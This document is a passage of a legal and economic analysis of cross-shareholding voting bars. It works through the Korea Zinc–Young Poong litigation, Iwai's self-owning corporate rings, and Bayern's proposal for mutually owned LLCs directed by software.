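Threshold rules can bar a friendly company from voting its reciprocal holding even when neither company controls the other. In the earlier example, a board could count on 30 of 100 votes and investors cast another 60. If the 30 belong to a partner company in which the board's own company holds 30%, Delaware's majority test doesn't stop the partner from voting, so challengers need 46 of the investors' 60 votes. Under the Japanese and Korean rules, the partner can't vote, so challengers need only 31 and don't have to prove that the two boards had a deal.

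Because threshold rules are so simple, they also apply too widely. If A holds 30% of B and a rival holds the other 70%, A has little say in how B votes, yet B loses its votes in A under the Japanese and Korean rules. A control test would let B vote, which makes more sense because A's directors can't expect favours from a company their rival controls.

A control test works better than a fixed threshold when a small stake gives a company real influence. Suppose A has 24% of B's votes, thousands of small investors hold the rest, and A's candidates win every election at B. Japan's one-quarter test lets B vote its shares in A, but a test of dominant influence could stop B from voting them.

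Health-Chem held only about 9% of Health Med's votes, so it too would have been below Japan's one-quarter threshold. If Health-Chem had not controlled Health Med in some other way, Health Med could have voted its 42% block under the Japanese rules.

A threshold rule can also miss a ring in which no two companies hold shares in each other. In the Hyundai ring, Kia holds shares in Hyundai Mobis, but Mobis has no direct stake in Kia, so Kia can vote those shares under Korea's one-tenth rule. Hyundai Motor's 35% stake in Kia would stop Kia from voting them only if Hyundai Motor were a subsidiary of Mobis, and Mobis owns far less than half of Hyundai Motor.

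## How managers used Korea's rule to silence a shareholder

Under Korea's one-tenth rule, a corporate shareholder can lose its votes in a company because the other side buys shares in it. The directors of Korea Zinc, a metals company, used the rule against Young Poong at two shareholder meetings in early 2025. Young Poong, a listed company, held about 25.4% of Korea Zinc and wanted to replace its board with the help of MBK Partners, a private equity firm. Courts have ruled on the two meetings at least seven times, with conflicting results, and the latest judgment is under appeal.

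### The purchase in January 2025

Young Poong asked in October 2024 for a special shareholders' meeting to elect new directors, according to its law firm, Shin & Kim. The meeting took place on January 23, 2025. The day before, an Australian company called Sun Metals Corporation (SMC) acquired 10.33% of Young Poong. Korea Zinc owned all of SMC through another Australian company, Sun Metals Holdings (SMH), so the purchase completed a loop:

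Korea Zinc → SMH → SMC → Young Poong → Korea Zinc

Jeon Jun-gang of the news site Insight reports that, according to Young Poong, SMC paid 57.5 billion won for the shares. The sellers were parties related to Korea Zinc's chairman, Choi Yun-beom.

Park Ki-deok, Korea Zinc's chief executive, chaired the meeting and refused to count Young Poong's votes, because Korea Zinc's group now held more than a tenth of Young Poong. The remaining shareholders elected candidates the company had proposed and capped the number of directors, which made it harder for challengers to win a majority by adding seats to the board.

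Later figures suggest how much the refusal could change. Park Han-sol (2026), in *Korea Zinc chairman's camp strengthens board control after winning audit committee seat*, put the alliance of Young Poong and MBK at around 42.1% of Korea Zinc and Choi's side, including friendly shareholders, at about 38.8%. Without Young Poong's 25.4%, the alliance would have only 16.7%, and Choi's side would have 38.8% out of the 74.6% that still counted, or 52% of the vote. The holdings in January 2025 may have been somewhat different, but the same mechanism helped Russell Best, whose share of the vote grew as the number of other votes fell.

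### From one Australian company to another

On March 7, the Seoul Central District Court suspended all the January resolutions except the introduction of cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate their votes on a few candidates. Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules "Yeongpung Voting Rights Restriction Unfair"* (2025) explains that the court based its decision on SMC's legal form. The court held that the one-tenth rule applies only if every company involved is a stock company, and it thought SMC had more in common with a limited company.

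According to the same article, Choi's side could get around the ruling by moving the Young Poong shares to SMH, which was a different type of company, and trying again.

Five days later, Korea Zinc announced that SMC had passed the shares up to SMH as a dividend in kind, paid in assets instead of cash. Korea Zinc said SMH was a "Public Company Limited by Shares" under Australian law and therefore plainly a stock company, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Zinc Repeatedly Forms Cross-Shareholding Ahead of Regular General Meeting* (2025). Young Poong's votes would again not count at the annual meeting on March 28.

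The transfer made no difference to who controlled the stake, since Korea Zinc owned all of both companies.

### The contest over 1,350 shares

Young Poong asked the court to order Korea Zinc to accept its votes, and the court refused on March 27, the day before the meeting. The alliance had proposed 17 candidates and the company 12. Asia Business Daily's *Court Rules in Favor of Korea Zinc* (2025) reported that only eight seats would be open if shareholders approved a cap of 19 directors.

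Young Poong responded at its own annual meeting that day by approving a stock dividend, which pays shareholders in new shares. This normally leaves everyone's percentage unchanged, but SMH's stake fell from 10.33% to 9.96%, probably because the new shares went to shareholders who held Young Poong's stock at an earlier date, before the Australian companies owned any.

SMH held 190,226 Young Poong shares. If that was 9.96% of the total, Young Poong now had about 1.91 million shares in total, and SMH needed fewer than 900 more to reach 10%. It bought 1,350 the next day, raising its stake to 10.03%. Korea Zinc's meeting was due to start at 9:00 but opened at 11:32, and the company again refused Young Poong's votes (Jeon So-yeon, 2026, *주총 직전 지분 샀다*).

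Those 1,350 shares would have cost around 408 million won at the average price SMC reportedly paid in January, about 302,000 won a share. Because of them, 5,262,450 Korea Zinc shares, the holding recorded in the Supreme Court's order, could not be voted. Any fixed threshold can produce a race like this, because a change of 0.07 percentage points in a stake in one company can decide whether a quarter of the votes in another count.

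### Two measurement dates

The purchases could matter only if the courts measured SMH's stake on the day of the meeting, because the record date, December 31, 2024, was three weeks before SMC bought its stake.

Young Poong also tried to exploit the gap between the two dates. It transferred its Korea Zinc shares to a subsidiary that the one-tenth rule would not affect. If the courts measured its holding on the day of the meeting, Young Poong could argue that it no longer owned any Korea Zinc shares, so there was no reciprocal holding.

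The Supreme Court had earlier decided that a reciprocal holding formed after the record date still counts if it exists on the day of the meeting. But the district court in Seoul held that the record date applies to the shareholder whose votes are in dispute, as Chambers explains.

| Holding | Date that counted | Effect in March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Korea Zinc group's shares in Young Poong | Day of the meeting | Shares bought after the record date counted |
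| Young Poong's shares in Korea Zinc | Record date | Moving them to a subsidiary afterward did not help |

Together, these answers gave Korea Zinc's board an advantage because, unlike Young Poong, it could keep changing its position after the record date. Each answer is reasonable by itself, since a board's influence over a shareholder matters at the moment of the vote, and the register at the record date is the normal way to identify who can vote.

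Using either date for both holdings would have helped Young Poong. On December 31, Korea Zinc's group had not yet bought the stake, and by March 28, Young Poong had transferred its own shares. A single record date would also stop purchases just before a meeting, although a board that planned ahead could buy before the record date.

### Why the Supreme Court ruled both ways

The Seoul High Court upheld the March restriction in June 2025. It found too little evidence that Korea Zinc had abused its right to defend itself or broken the fair trade law. It also said the law on reciprocal holdings was meant partly "to ensure the stability of management rights", according to Asia Business Daily's *Court Dismisses Injunction to Suspend Korea Zinc AGM Resolutions* (2025). On that reading, a board that uses the rule to stay in office is acting as the law intends, which is nearly the opposite of what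 the American judges who developed Delaware's rule thought.

Young Poong replied that it had been Korea Zinc's largest shareholder for more than 50 years and that its opponents had created only the appearance of a reciprocal holding. It also stressed that this was a preliminary case. The High Court had said that a full trial would allow more time to examine the evidence.

In early April 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed Young Poong's final appeal in that case. Korea Zinc (2026) announced that the ruling cleared its management of all the allegations, but this overstated a decision about whether to grant an injunction.

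On August 28, the Supreme Court ruled against Korea Zinc over the January meeting. It found no error in the lower court's view that SMC was neither the same as a Korean stock company nor most similar to one, as Lee Hyo-jin (2026) reports in *Supreme Court rules Korea Zinc's SMC-based restriction of Young Poong's voting rights 'unlawful'*. SMC was a proprietary company, an Australian form for closely held businesses. It could not list on a stock exchange, and it could have only a limited number of shareholders, who could not freely transfer their shares.

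The two outcomes are compatible because different companies held the Young Poong shares, SMC at the January meeting and SMH in March. Of the two, only SMH was the kind of company the rule covers.

Korea Zinc said the August ruling did not affect its current board, because that board dated from the March meeting (Hur 2026, *Supreme Court Rules “KoreaZinc’s Restriction on Youngpoong’s Voting Rights Was Unlawful”*). The ruling confirmed that the first attempt to restrict Youngpoong's voting rights was unlawful but left the second in place.

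The distinction is hard to justify by the rule's purpose. A parent has the same power over a wholly owned proprietary company as over a wholly owned public one, and SMC's limit on shareholder numbers made no practical difference because it had only one shareholder. The restriction also lets companies avoid the rule in ordinary cases. If a Korean company holds 15% of a friendly partner through a proprietary subsidiary, the reasoning about SMC suggests that the partner could keep its votes.

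### The friendly stake at JB Financial

The one-tenth rule has also worked against a board. During a campaign at JB Financial Group, the activist fund Align Partners Capital Management argued that the company had formed a reciprocal holding through an investment partnership, and it obtained an injunction that stopped the friendly stake from being voted. Chambers describes such holdings as a traditional way for Korean companies to secure support.

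This is the situation in which a threshold rule makes most sense, because the votes it removed were friendly to management.

In the Korea Zinc case, the roles were reversed, because management relied on the rule to block the votes of Young Poong, a shareholder that was trying to remove the board. Korea Zinc's 10% stake in Young Poong plainly gave it no say over how Young Poong voted, since the two were fighting each other. But the statute's test is based only on the number of shares held, so it applies whether the two companies are allies or opponents.

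### Whether the purpose matters

In July 2026, the Seoul Central District Court ordered Park Ki-deok to pay Young Poong 100 million won in damages for refusing its votes at the January meeting. Park was Korea Zinc's chief executive and a director of SMC, and he had said the restriction was meant to defend management's control. The court held that he had acted intentionally, because he had had time to check the law and went ahead even though Young Poong had asked him to postpone the meeting for a legal review. The court also thought the cap on directors and the company's candidates would probably have failed if Young Poong had voted (Yang Gil-mo, iNews24).

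The payment was less than 0.2% of the reported price of the Young Poong stake, so the amount alone might not deter another board, though the prospect of personal liability might. The court left open the harder question of whether a board with the same motive could rely on a holding that met every statutory requirement. It did not have to decide this because SMC was the wrong kind of company, so the refusal had no basis in the statute.

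Another panel of the same court addressed that question on November 12, when it annulled the charter changes and director elections from Korea Zinc's March meeting. It rejected Young Poong's arguments that the two companies did not have a reciprocal holding in the legal sense. But according to Jeon Jun-gang, it held that Korea Zinc could not use the rule to take away an existing shareholder's votes to defend management. The judges did not give detailed reasons in court.

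Korea Zinc is appealing, arguing that the judgment conflicts with earlier Supreme Court decisions, including the one from April. It says courts should apply the rule objectively and consistently, without asking why someone created the holding (Lee Seung-yong, 2026, *법원 제동에 고려아연 즉각 항소*).

A fixed percentage has some advantages over a general test of purpose. The chair of a meeting has to decide quickly which votes count, and a percentage is much easier to check than a motive. A test of purpose could also weaken the rule where it is most useful. A board in JB Financial's position could say that it had formed the holding for business reasons, and investors would again have to prove a secret understanding.

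Courts can avoid that problem by looking at purpose only when directors use the rule against an opponent. The November judgment, as reported, is limited to that situation. A friendly partner would still lose its votes automatically, whatever the reason for the holding, but a board could not create a reciprocal holding to strip a hostile shareholder of its votes.

Delaware reaches a similar result with two separate rules. Its majority test applies regardless of motive, and the duty of loyalty covers directors who use their powers to stay in office. The majority test would not have stopped Young Poong from voting, because a 10% stake is far short of a majority of the votes. Young Poong would therefore have had little need to rely on the duty of loyalty.

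### The board and the Fair Trade Commission

Choi's side still controls the board. At a special meeting on September 9, 2026, the board grew from 14 members to 19. Choi's side went from nine seats to 12 and the alliance from five to seven. Choi's candidate won the most closely watched election, for a seat on the audit committee, with almost 82% of the votes at the meeting.

Korean law caps the votes of a largest shareholder and its related parties at 3% in elections for that kind of seat, so the two sides' large holdings mattered much less than usual, and institutions and other investors had a greater say. The result suggests that many of them preferred Choi's candidate, so Korea Zinc's board appears to have had some support among outside shareholders. But the vote does not show that Choi's side would have won in 2025 if Young Poong's 25.4% had counted.

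By December 2, the alliance had asked a court to suspend six directors, Lee Seung-yong reported. If all six come from Choi's side and the court agrees, the alliance would have seven of the 13 directors still able to act. Nine directors' terms end at the next annual meeting, due in March 2027, so some of the contested directors may complete their terms before the appeal is over.

The Korea Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, is examining the loop separately. Korean competition law forbids new circular shareholdings among affiliated companies in large business groups, but the ban covers only domestic affiliates. The commission has to decide whether Korea Zinc unlawfully evaded it by using Australian companies.

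The commission's staff sent Korea Zinc a report on the suspected violations and possible sanctions in April 2026. Korea Zinc says that the ban does not directly cover a foreign company and that the courts rejected the fair trade argument in the case about the March meeting. The alliance says that the Australian companies let Korea Zinc achieve what the law forbids at home. On December 6, Jeon So-yeon reported that the commission was still considering the case.

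### How far the Korean case goes

Korea Zinc's directors used a rule against entrenchment to protect their own positions, and it worked for a time. A company can refuse votes immediately, and the shareholder then has to go to court to get them back. The court suspended most of the January resolutions after six weeks, but the directors elected in March had been in office for more than 19 months when a court annulled their election. That judgment has been appealed and is not final.

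The case is a weaker guide to other countries, because Korea's rule is unusually easy to trigger. Japan's rule would have required a quarter of Young Poong's votes, which would have cost about 139 billion won at the January price if each share had one vote. The Korean directors could also easily buy the shares they needed, because people connected to their chairman already owned them. A corporate shareholder is much harder to silence if its own owners refuse to sell. If the November judgment survives the appeal, Korean boards will probably lose this defence too.

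The tactic also works only against shareholders that are companies, because it requires buying a tenth of the shareholder's own shares. If Young Poong's shareholders had held the Korea Zinc shares directly, SMH's purchases could not have taken away any of their votes.

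## Rings of many small shareholdings

The rules covered so far measure what one company, together with its subsidiaries, holds in another. Companies can keep each stake under the limit by spreading the same votes among more partners. No two of them then have a large reciprocal holding, but together they can outvote all other shareholders at each company's meeting.

### Twelve companies with 5% each

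In 1999, Iwai showed how small shareholdings could add up to a majority. He had argued that two companies with majority stakes in each other would be free of human control, and he expected the objection that the law often forbids such large stakes. France limited reciprocal holdings to 10%, and Japan and the United States generally limited banks to 5% of another company. So he imagined twelve companies that each hold 5% of every other, which means that 55% of each company belongs to the other eleven. With fifty-two companies, stakes of 1% are enough for a majority. Iwai concluded that it was "practically impossible" to prevent companies from becoming their own owners if they wanted to.

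If *n* companies each hold a fraction *s* of the shares in each of the others, the group holds (*n* − 1)*s* of each company's shares. The table gives the smallest ring that holds a majority of each member's shares and the smallest that leaves no outside shareholders.

| Largest stake allowed | Companies needed for a majority | Group's share of each | Companies needed for full closure |
|---|---|---|---|
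| Just under 25% | 4 | Almost 75% | 6 |
| 10% | 7 | 60% | 11 |
| 5% | 12 | 55% | 21 |
| 3% | 18 | 51% | 35 |
| 1% | 52 | 51% | 101 |

Under a rule like Germany's, which applies only above 25%, five companies with exactly 25% of each other would be enough for full closure.

Any limit above zero still allows a ring, but lowering the limit makes a ring harder to build because it takes more companies. Each company holds shares in all the others, so a ring of twelve needs 132 separate shareholdings and a ring of fifty-two needs 2,652.

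### Control with less than half the shares

Because turnout is low, a ring can usually win a vote with less than a majority of the shares. If three-quarters of the outside shares vote, all against the board, a ring with 43% still wins. Ten companies that each hold 5% of every other would be enough, since the other nine would hold 45% of each. If a third of the outside votes go to the board at the same turnout, six companies are enough. The other five hold 25% of each, and the board wins with about 44% of all shares to 38%.

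Economists have long treated stakes well below half as enough for control. Crama and Leruth (2005), in *Control and voting power in corporate networks*, report that studies of share ownership have used cut-offs for control between 10% and 30%. They prefer the Banzhaf index, which is the probability that a shareholder could change the result by switching sides if everyone voted at random. In one of their examples, the largest shareholder has an index of 0.55 with only 13% of the shares, while two others hold 7% and 4% and small investors hold the rest.

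That result depends heavily on the assumption that small shareholders vote randomly. When thousands of them vote independently, their votes largely cancel out. In a fight over the board, though, many may follow the same adviser and vote the same way, so a ring would need a good deal more than 13% to be safe.

### Who owns the ring

Iwai cites several earlier writers who imagined a company without human owners. Martin Wolff, writing in 1938, thought such a company would resemble a foundation. Alfred Conard called it "holderless" in 1976. In 1986 Meir Dan-Cohen, who pictured the company as a machine with artificial intelligence, called it "ownerless" and "personless".

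Iwai disagrees with all of them. In law, a company is a thing that can be owned, so he thinks a company that has displaced its human owners must own itself. He considers it the most complete legal person, because no one else can direct it.

The dispute is mostly about labels, since the directors make the decisions on either view. It is more useful to follow the money. Suppose that each of the twelve companies has a business worth 1 and no debts, and let *V* be the value of all the shares in one company. Its assets are the business and 5% of each of the other eleven companies, so:

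*V* = 1 + 0.55*V*

This gives *V* ≈ 2.22, so the outside shareholders' 45% is worth exactly 1. They hold a minority of the shares but have a claim to the full value of the businesses, because the companies' claims on one another cancel out. The ring of twelve therefore has human owners in the financial sense, but they can't outvote the companies.

In a fully closed ring, the equation becomes *V* = 1 + *V*, which has no solution. Any dividend goes to another member of the ring, so no payment on the shares reaches a person. Wolff's comparison fits this case best, because a foundation also has assets and managers but no shareholders. However, a foundation normally has a stated purpose and often a public supervisor, and a closed ring need not have either.

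Iwai wanted to explain why Japanese managers put the survival and growth of the company ahead of returns to shareholders, while American managers were expected to do the opposite. He still sees a large gap, and *What is a Business Corporation?* (Iwai, 2025) starts from a 1991 survey in which Japanese, German and French managers did not regard the company as belonging only to its shareholders.

### What it costs to build one

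Companies can form a ring with almost no cash by swapping new shares. Suppose each of the twelve starts with 450 shares, all held by outsiders, and issues 50 new ones to each of the other eleven. Each company then has 1,000 shares, and the other eleven hold 550 of them. If the companies are equally valuable, the payments cancel out, as they do between two companies.

The outside shareholders don't lose money on the swap either. Each share was worth 1/450 of a business before the swap and is worth the same amount after it (2.22 ÷ 1,000). But their portion of the votes has fallen from 100% to 45%.

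Shareholders may be able to prevent this. Delaware directors can issue new shares only up to the number authorised in the company's charter, and shareholders must approve an increase. EU law generally requires a shareholders' meeting to approve new shares or to authorise the board to issue them. Boards often already have some authority to issue shares, but a plan that more than doubles the number of shares would be hard to hide.

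Buying out the remaining outside shareholders is much more expensive. Their 45% is worth as much as all the businesses put together, so at a fair price the ring would have to pay that whole amount. Profits alone could never buy out every outsider, because the remaining outside shares still carry a claim to the full value of the businesses, and their price rises as their number falls. If the businesses earn 8% a year and the ring spends all of it on outsiders' shares, the number of those shares halves about every nine years.

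A ring could buy out its last human shareholders more quickly by borrowing. Iwai describes how a corporate raider can buy a company with money borrowed against the company's own assets and, in theory, put up no capital. A ring could use the same method and then repay the lenders from profits. Some of the shareholders would probably sell for less than full value, because they can't elect the board and so can't make it pay dividends.

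### How a ring votes

A ring keeps its directors in office only if its members vote together, and each member's vote depends on boards that other members helped to elect. This circularity is a problem for the standard models of control. Crama and Leruth describe a ring in which each company is the sole owner of the next. If one company starts with a "no" and the rest with a "yes", and each then repeatedly copies its owner's vote, the "no" moves round the ring one company at a time and the vote never settles.

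Levy and Szafarz (2011), in *Corporate Control with Cross-Ownership*, solve this by having the companies vote one at a time, in random order, until nobody's vote changes. In their basic example, two outside shareholders each own 30% of company C and 30% of company D, and each company owns 40% of the other. The outsiders' combined 60% decides any vote on which they agree. If they disagree, the 40% cross-holdings decide the outcome, because C has the deciding votes in D and D has them in C. The two companies can then settle on either answer, depending on the order of voting.

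Lucian Bebchuk and two co-authors argued in 2000 that reciprocal holdings let an outside shareholder control companies with a very small investment. Levy and Szafarz reply that a second outsider could buy a slightly larger stake. They think the managers inside the loop benefit most.

The German insurer Allianz is a real example. According to ownership figures from 1998, four of its shareholders were companies in which Allianz also held shares.

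| Partner | Its stake in Allianz | Allianz's stake in it |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | 25% | 25% |
| Dresdner Bank | 10% | 22.5% |
| Hypo-Bank | 10% | 22.6% |
| Deutsche Bank | 10% | 5% |

The four partners together held 55% of Allianz, the same as the group's share in Iwai's ring of twelve, although no single partner's stake was close to a majority. Levy and Szafarz extended the Banzhaf index to loops and calculated that Allianz had an index of 59.4% over itself. Munich Re had 35.9%, and the two largest shareholders outside the loop had 5% each. The indices need not add up to 100%. They warn that the figure for Allianz is probably too high, because they had no data on many of the partners' shareholders and treated those shareholders' votes as neutral.

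On these rounded figures, Germany's limit on reciprocal holdings would not have applied. If votes matched shares, Japan's one-quarter rule would have stopped Munich Re from voting at Allianz. Korea's one-tenth rule would have stopped Dresdner Bank and Hypo-Bank as well, so of these shareholders only Deutsche Bank, with 10%, could have voted. Threshold rules can therefore block votes in a ring of a few large stakes, but in Japan or Korea they would have no effect on twelve companies with 5% each.

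Such a ring has a different weakness because it needs many loyal members. Karos and Peters (2015), in *Indirect control and power in mutual control structures*, offer a way to trace indirect control. One starts with a set of shareholders, adds every company they control, and repeats this with the enlarged set until there are no more companies to add. By this method, in a ring of three companies where each controls the next, any one of them controls all three, including itself.

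Under this method, any eleven of Iwai's twelve companies control the ring if control means a majority of the shares. The eleven hold 55% of the twelfth, and once it joins them, the group holds 55% of every member. Ten companies hold only 50% of each of the other two, which is not a majority. If those two vote against the ten and every outside shareholder joins them, they have 55% of the votes at each of the ten companies and can replace all ten boards.

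A ring with more members is harder to break. If fifteen companies each hold 5% of every other, the group holds 70% of each company, and five members would have to defect before the rest could be outvoted. A board also has good reason not to defect alone, because the other members can vote it out at the next meeting.

### Rules that cover more than two companies

American law has one rule specifically for rings, section 20(c) of the Investment Company Act of 1940 (*Proxies; voting trusts; circular ownership* in the U.S. Code). It forbids a registered investment company, such as a mutual fund, to buy voting shares in a company if it knows that the two have cross-ownership or circular ownership, or will have it after the purchase.

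Cross-ownership means that two companies each own more than 3% of the other's voting shares. Circular ownership means that, in a group of at least three companies, each owns more than 3% of another member's voting shares and has more than 3% of its own held by another member. A fund whose purchase creates either kind of ownership has one year after finding out to undo it.

This definition would cover a ring like Hyundai's, in which no two companies hold shares in each other, if a registered fund were a member. It would also cover twelve funds that each held 5% of every other. But it applies to each stake separately. If eighteen funds each held exactly 3% of every other, the other seventeen would together own 51% of each fund, and all eighteen would still comply with section 20(c).

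The section also applies only to registered funds. The U.S. Code exempts a fund that has no more than 100 owners and makes no public offering. Ordinary businesses are usually outside the Act too, although a ring could bring them closer to being covered. The Act can treat a company as an investment company if more than 40% of its assets are securities, leaving out government securities and shares in majority-owned subsidiaries. In the twelve-company example, each company has a business worth 1 and shares in the others worth 1.22, so securities make up 55% of its assets. A company that mainly runs another kind of business can still be exempt, and one with a lot of debt-financed equipment might be below 40% anyway.

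Levy and Szafarz wrote in 2011 that the American fund industry also has significant cross-ownership, and mentioned BlackRock, State Street and PNC. These are financial companies, not registered funds, so section 20(c) does not stop them from buying one another's shares.

#### Acting in concert

Disclosure and takeover laws add up the stakes of shareholders who cooperate. In the United States, investors who act as a group in buying, holding or selling a listed company's shares count as one person and must disclose their position if together they own more than 5%. Under the EU's takeover directive, even a tacit agreement can make investors "persons acting in concert" if they aim to acquire control. If their combined stake passes the national threshold, often 30%, they generally have to offer to buy everyone else's shares.

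Neither remedy works very well against a ring. Disclosure warns investors but lets the ring keep its votes. A compulsory offer is expensive, which may stop some rings from forming. But if a ring can raise the money and the outside shareholders accept, it ends up with fewer outside shareholders than before.

It can also be hard to prove that the companies are cooperating. Twelve boards that support one another every year may have an understanding, or each may back existing directors out of habit, as many investors do. If the same AI model ran all twelve companies, they might support one another without any agreement.

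#### Joint control

The rules on subsidiaries generally require a single parent, but a ring divides control among many companies. Under the British definition, a shareholder that relies on a voting agreement must control a majority of the voting rights "alone", so a company that shares control with ten others does not qualify as a parent.

French law recognises joint control, which exists when people acting in concert determine the decisions of a company's shareholder meetings in practice. If the twelve companies were French, an outside shareholder in company A could argue that A and ten partners jointly control company B, so article L233-31 bars B from voting its shares in A. If a court accepted this argument for every pair, none of the twelve could vote its shares in the others, and the outside shareholders would elect all twelve boards with their 45%. It is unclear whether a French court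 would accept it, because the article bars votes held by companies that the issuer controls and does not mention joint control.

Korea's ban on new circular shareholdings applies to the loop as a whole, but twelve companies with no common controller might not count as a single business group.

#### Delaware's broader standards

In Delaware, a shareholder could argue that the shares inside the ring "belong to" the company that issued them. That argument succeeded against Health-Chem, which in effect owned about 40% of itself (95% of 42%).

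Each of Iwai's twelve companies owns far less of itself. Suppose company A pays a dividend of 100, and every other company in the ring passes on whatever it receives. Outside shareholders get 45 and the other eleven companies get 5 each. Each of the eleven pays 5% of its 5 back to A, for a total of 2.75. Money that passes through two or more of them before reaching A raises the total to 5.50. By this measure A owns only 5.5% of itself, and a court would find it difficult to say that all of the 55% held by the other companies belongs to A. Those shares belong to the group, and section 160(c) has no category for shares that belong to a group.

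The duty of loyalty is a better tool because it covers directors who issue shares to friendly companies to secure their own re-election, however small each stake. An outside shareholder could ask a court to cancel the shares or suspend their votes. She would have to show why the directors made the swap, and sue before the ring bought her out.

### Could a law stop such rings?

Iwai was right that a ring can get under any fixed limit on individual stakes by adding members. But "practically impossible" is too strong, because a legislature could set a limit for the whole ring. For example, it could suspend the votes of every company connected to the issuer by a loop of shareholdings if together those companies held more than 20% of the issuer. Iwai's twelve companies would then lose their votes in one another, whatever the size of each stake.

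Computers could find the loops. Crama and Leruth tested their program on a database of companies connected with the Seoul stock exchange, which covered about 2,080 firms and 2,240 shareholdings and contained many loops. For 627 of the 667 companies with known shareholders, all five runs of the program identified the same most powerful shareholder.

Deciding which loops should count is harder. A regulator could use an index of voting power, but it would have to choose one, and Bertini, Mercik and Stach (2016) compare five competing models of indirect control. Counting every loop would be simpler but would include too many companies. Banks and insurers hold small stakes in many listed companies, including other banks and insurers, so chains of tiny holdings probably connect companies that have never tried to protect one another's boards. Such investors could easily hold more than 20% of a large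 listed company between them, and the rule would stop them from voting too. Exempting the smallest stakes would let them vote, but a ring could then use stakes of that size to avoid the rule.

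## LLCs, trusts and other holders outside the rules

Most voting bars apply when one corporation holds shares in another, so a circular holding can fall outside the rule if either entity has a different legal form. Korean courts refused to apply the one-tenth rule to shares held by an Australian proprietary company, and the Delaware court in *Best Lock* left open whether a partnership's shares belonged to the company that had paid for 87% of the partnership. Limited liability companies (LLCs) and trusts leave wider gaps. An LLC has members instead of shareholders, and they set most of its rules in a contract called the operating agreement. A trustee holds shares in its own name for someone else's benefit.

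### What Delaware's 2021 amendment leaves out

Delaware's 2021 amendment, which the law firm Troutman (2021) summarises, stops an LLC from voting its shares in a corporation that controls it. It does not restrict how companies vote in an LLC they own, because section 160(c) removes votes only from a corporation's capital stock, and an LLC has none. The section therefore does not apply to two LLCs that own each other.

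### Bayern's two companies

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, built a technique on this difference. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, observed that the digital currency Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank account. He suggested that an LLC with no members could give such software a legal identity, so that it could own property and make contracts. Some states might insist that an LLC have a member, and Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, offers a version for them. It has four steps:

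1. A founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and is the only member of each.
2. The founder gives each an operating agreement that can leave every decision to software.
3. A admits B as a member, and B admits A.
4. The founder leaves both.

Each LLC's only member is now the other LLC. The software doesn't have to be intelligent. One of Bayern's examples is a program that buys online storage from large providers and resells it.

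Bayern argues that the typical LLC statute has no equivalent of the corporate voting bar, because legislators wrote that bar for public companies whose directors might use cross-held shares to keep their seats. Bayern also argues that this structure would work even with a bar, because the operating agreement already requires each LLC to do what the software decides, so neither needs to vote as a member of the other.

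### The claims under Delaware law

The subchapter on members in Delaware's *Limited Liability Company Act* does not bar voting cross-held interests. It leaves voting to the LLC agreement, which may give members votes on any basis or no votes at all. An LLC also counts as a "person" under the Act, so it can be a member of another LLC.

Under section 18-702 of the Delaware Code, an interest that an LLC acquires in itself is cancelled unless the LLC agreement provides otherwise. If two members each own half of an LLC and the LLC buys one of them out, the purchased half is cancelled and the other member owns the whole company. For voting purposes, this has the same effect as barring votes on treasury shares, but it is only a default. The rule also doesn't cover cross-holdings, so if two LLCs own interests in each other, both interests survive.

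A founder could try to exploit the default with a single LLC by overriding the cancellation in the LLC agreement and then assigning the whole interest to the LLC itself. Under section 18-704, someone to whom a sole member voluntarily assigns the entire interest normally becomes a member. Read literally, these provisions might make the LLC its own sole member. A court could easily reject that reading because membership normally implies a relationship between two persons, but using two LLCs avoids this problem.

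Bayern's second claim is right about everyday business. An agreement can take away all the members' votes and even allow amendments without any member's approval. But votes would still be useful to the pair if the agreement doesn't say how to amend it, because the default for LLCs formed since 2012 requires the approval of all the members. A is B's only member, so A's software could rewrite B's agreement, and B's software could rewrite A's. A voting bar would have removed that power and left both LLCs with whatever rules the founder wrote.

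The same freedom lets a founder who is worried about the software give a person or a charity a veto over changes to the agreement. Section 18-302 allows an agreement to require the approval of someone who is not a party to it before any amendment, but it does not make this mandatory.

#### Getting out, and staying in existence

The founder has to plan the exit because, under section 18-603 of the Delaware Code, a member may resign only as the LLC agreement allows. Assigning the interests may be simpler. If the founder assigns the entire interest in A to B and the entire interest in B to A, the default rules make each LLC the other's member and end the founder's membership in both.

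After that, hardly anyone inside the structure could ask a court to end it. Section 18-802 of the Delaware Code allows a court to dissolve an LLC when it can't reasonably carry on business under its agreement, but only a member or manager, or someone acting for one, can apply. A's only member is B. Delaware's attorney general, however, can ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's registration for abuse of its powers.

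Because each LLC is the other's only member, the bankruptcy of one can cause both to fail. By default, a member that files for bankruptcy stops being a member. If A went bankrupt, B would have no members and would dissolve unless somebody joined in time. The founder can change this default in the agreement.

Fiduciary duty provides less protection here than in a corporation. When *Speiser* and *Best Lock* exposed gaps in section 160(c), Delaware's judges could rely on the directors' duty of loyalty. Delaware lets an LLC agreement remove fiduciary duties, leaving only an implied promise of good faith and fair dealing. In Bayern's pair, the two LLCs are the only members who could enforce that promise.

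#### A loop with one corporation and one LLC

An LLC may also weaken the voting bar for corporations. This is an inference from the wording of the two statutes, and no court has endorsed it in the cases discussed here.

Suppose an LLC owns all the shares of a corporation, and the corporation is the LLC's only member. If the corporation can direct the LLC, section 160(c) bars the LLC from voting the shares. No one can then vote the corporation's shares, so its directors stay in office.

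Suppose the LLC's agreement gives its member no votes and leaves every decision to software. Under the Delaware Code's test for non-corporate holders, the LLC cannot vote the shares if the corporation has a majority of the LLC's voting power or controls it in some other way. Here the corporation does neither, so the LLC could vote all the shares, and its software would choose the corporation's board.

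A challenger could still argue, as Baker did against Speiser, that the shares really belong to the corporation. That argument would be strong if the corporation received all the LLC's profits. But Delaware allows a person to be an LLC's sole member without contributing money or sharing in its profits. The corporation could then be a member in name only, and a court would have to look at where the money for the shares came from. If the corporation had supplied it, the reasoning in *Uni-Marts* and *Haft* would favour the challenger.

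### Would a court allow it?

The lawyer Matthew Scherer has argued, in blog posts and a 2019 article, that courts would not tolerate an LLC with no members. According to Bayern, Scherer relies partly on definitions. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. He also thinks judges would reject a memberless LLC as an absurd result, because legislators expected humans to have ultimate control.

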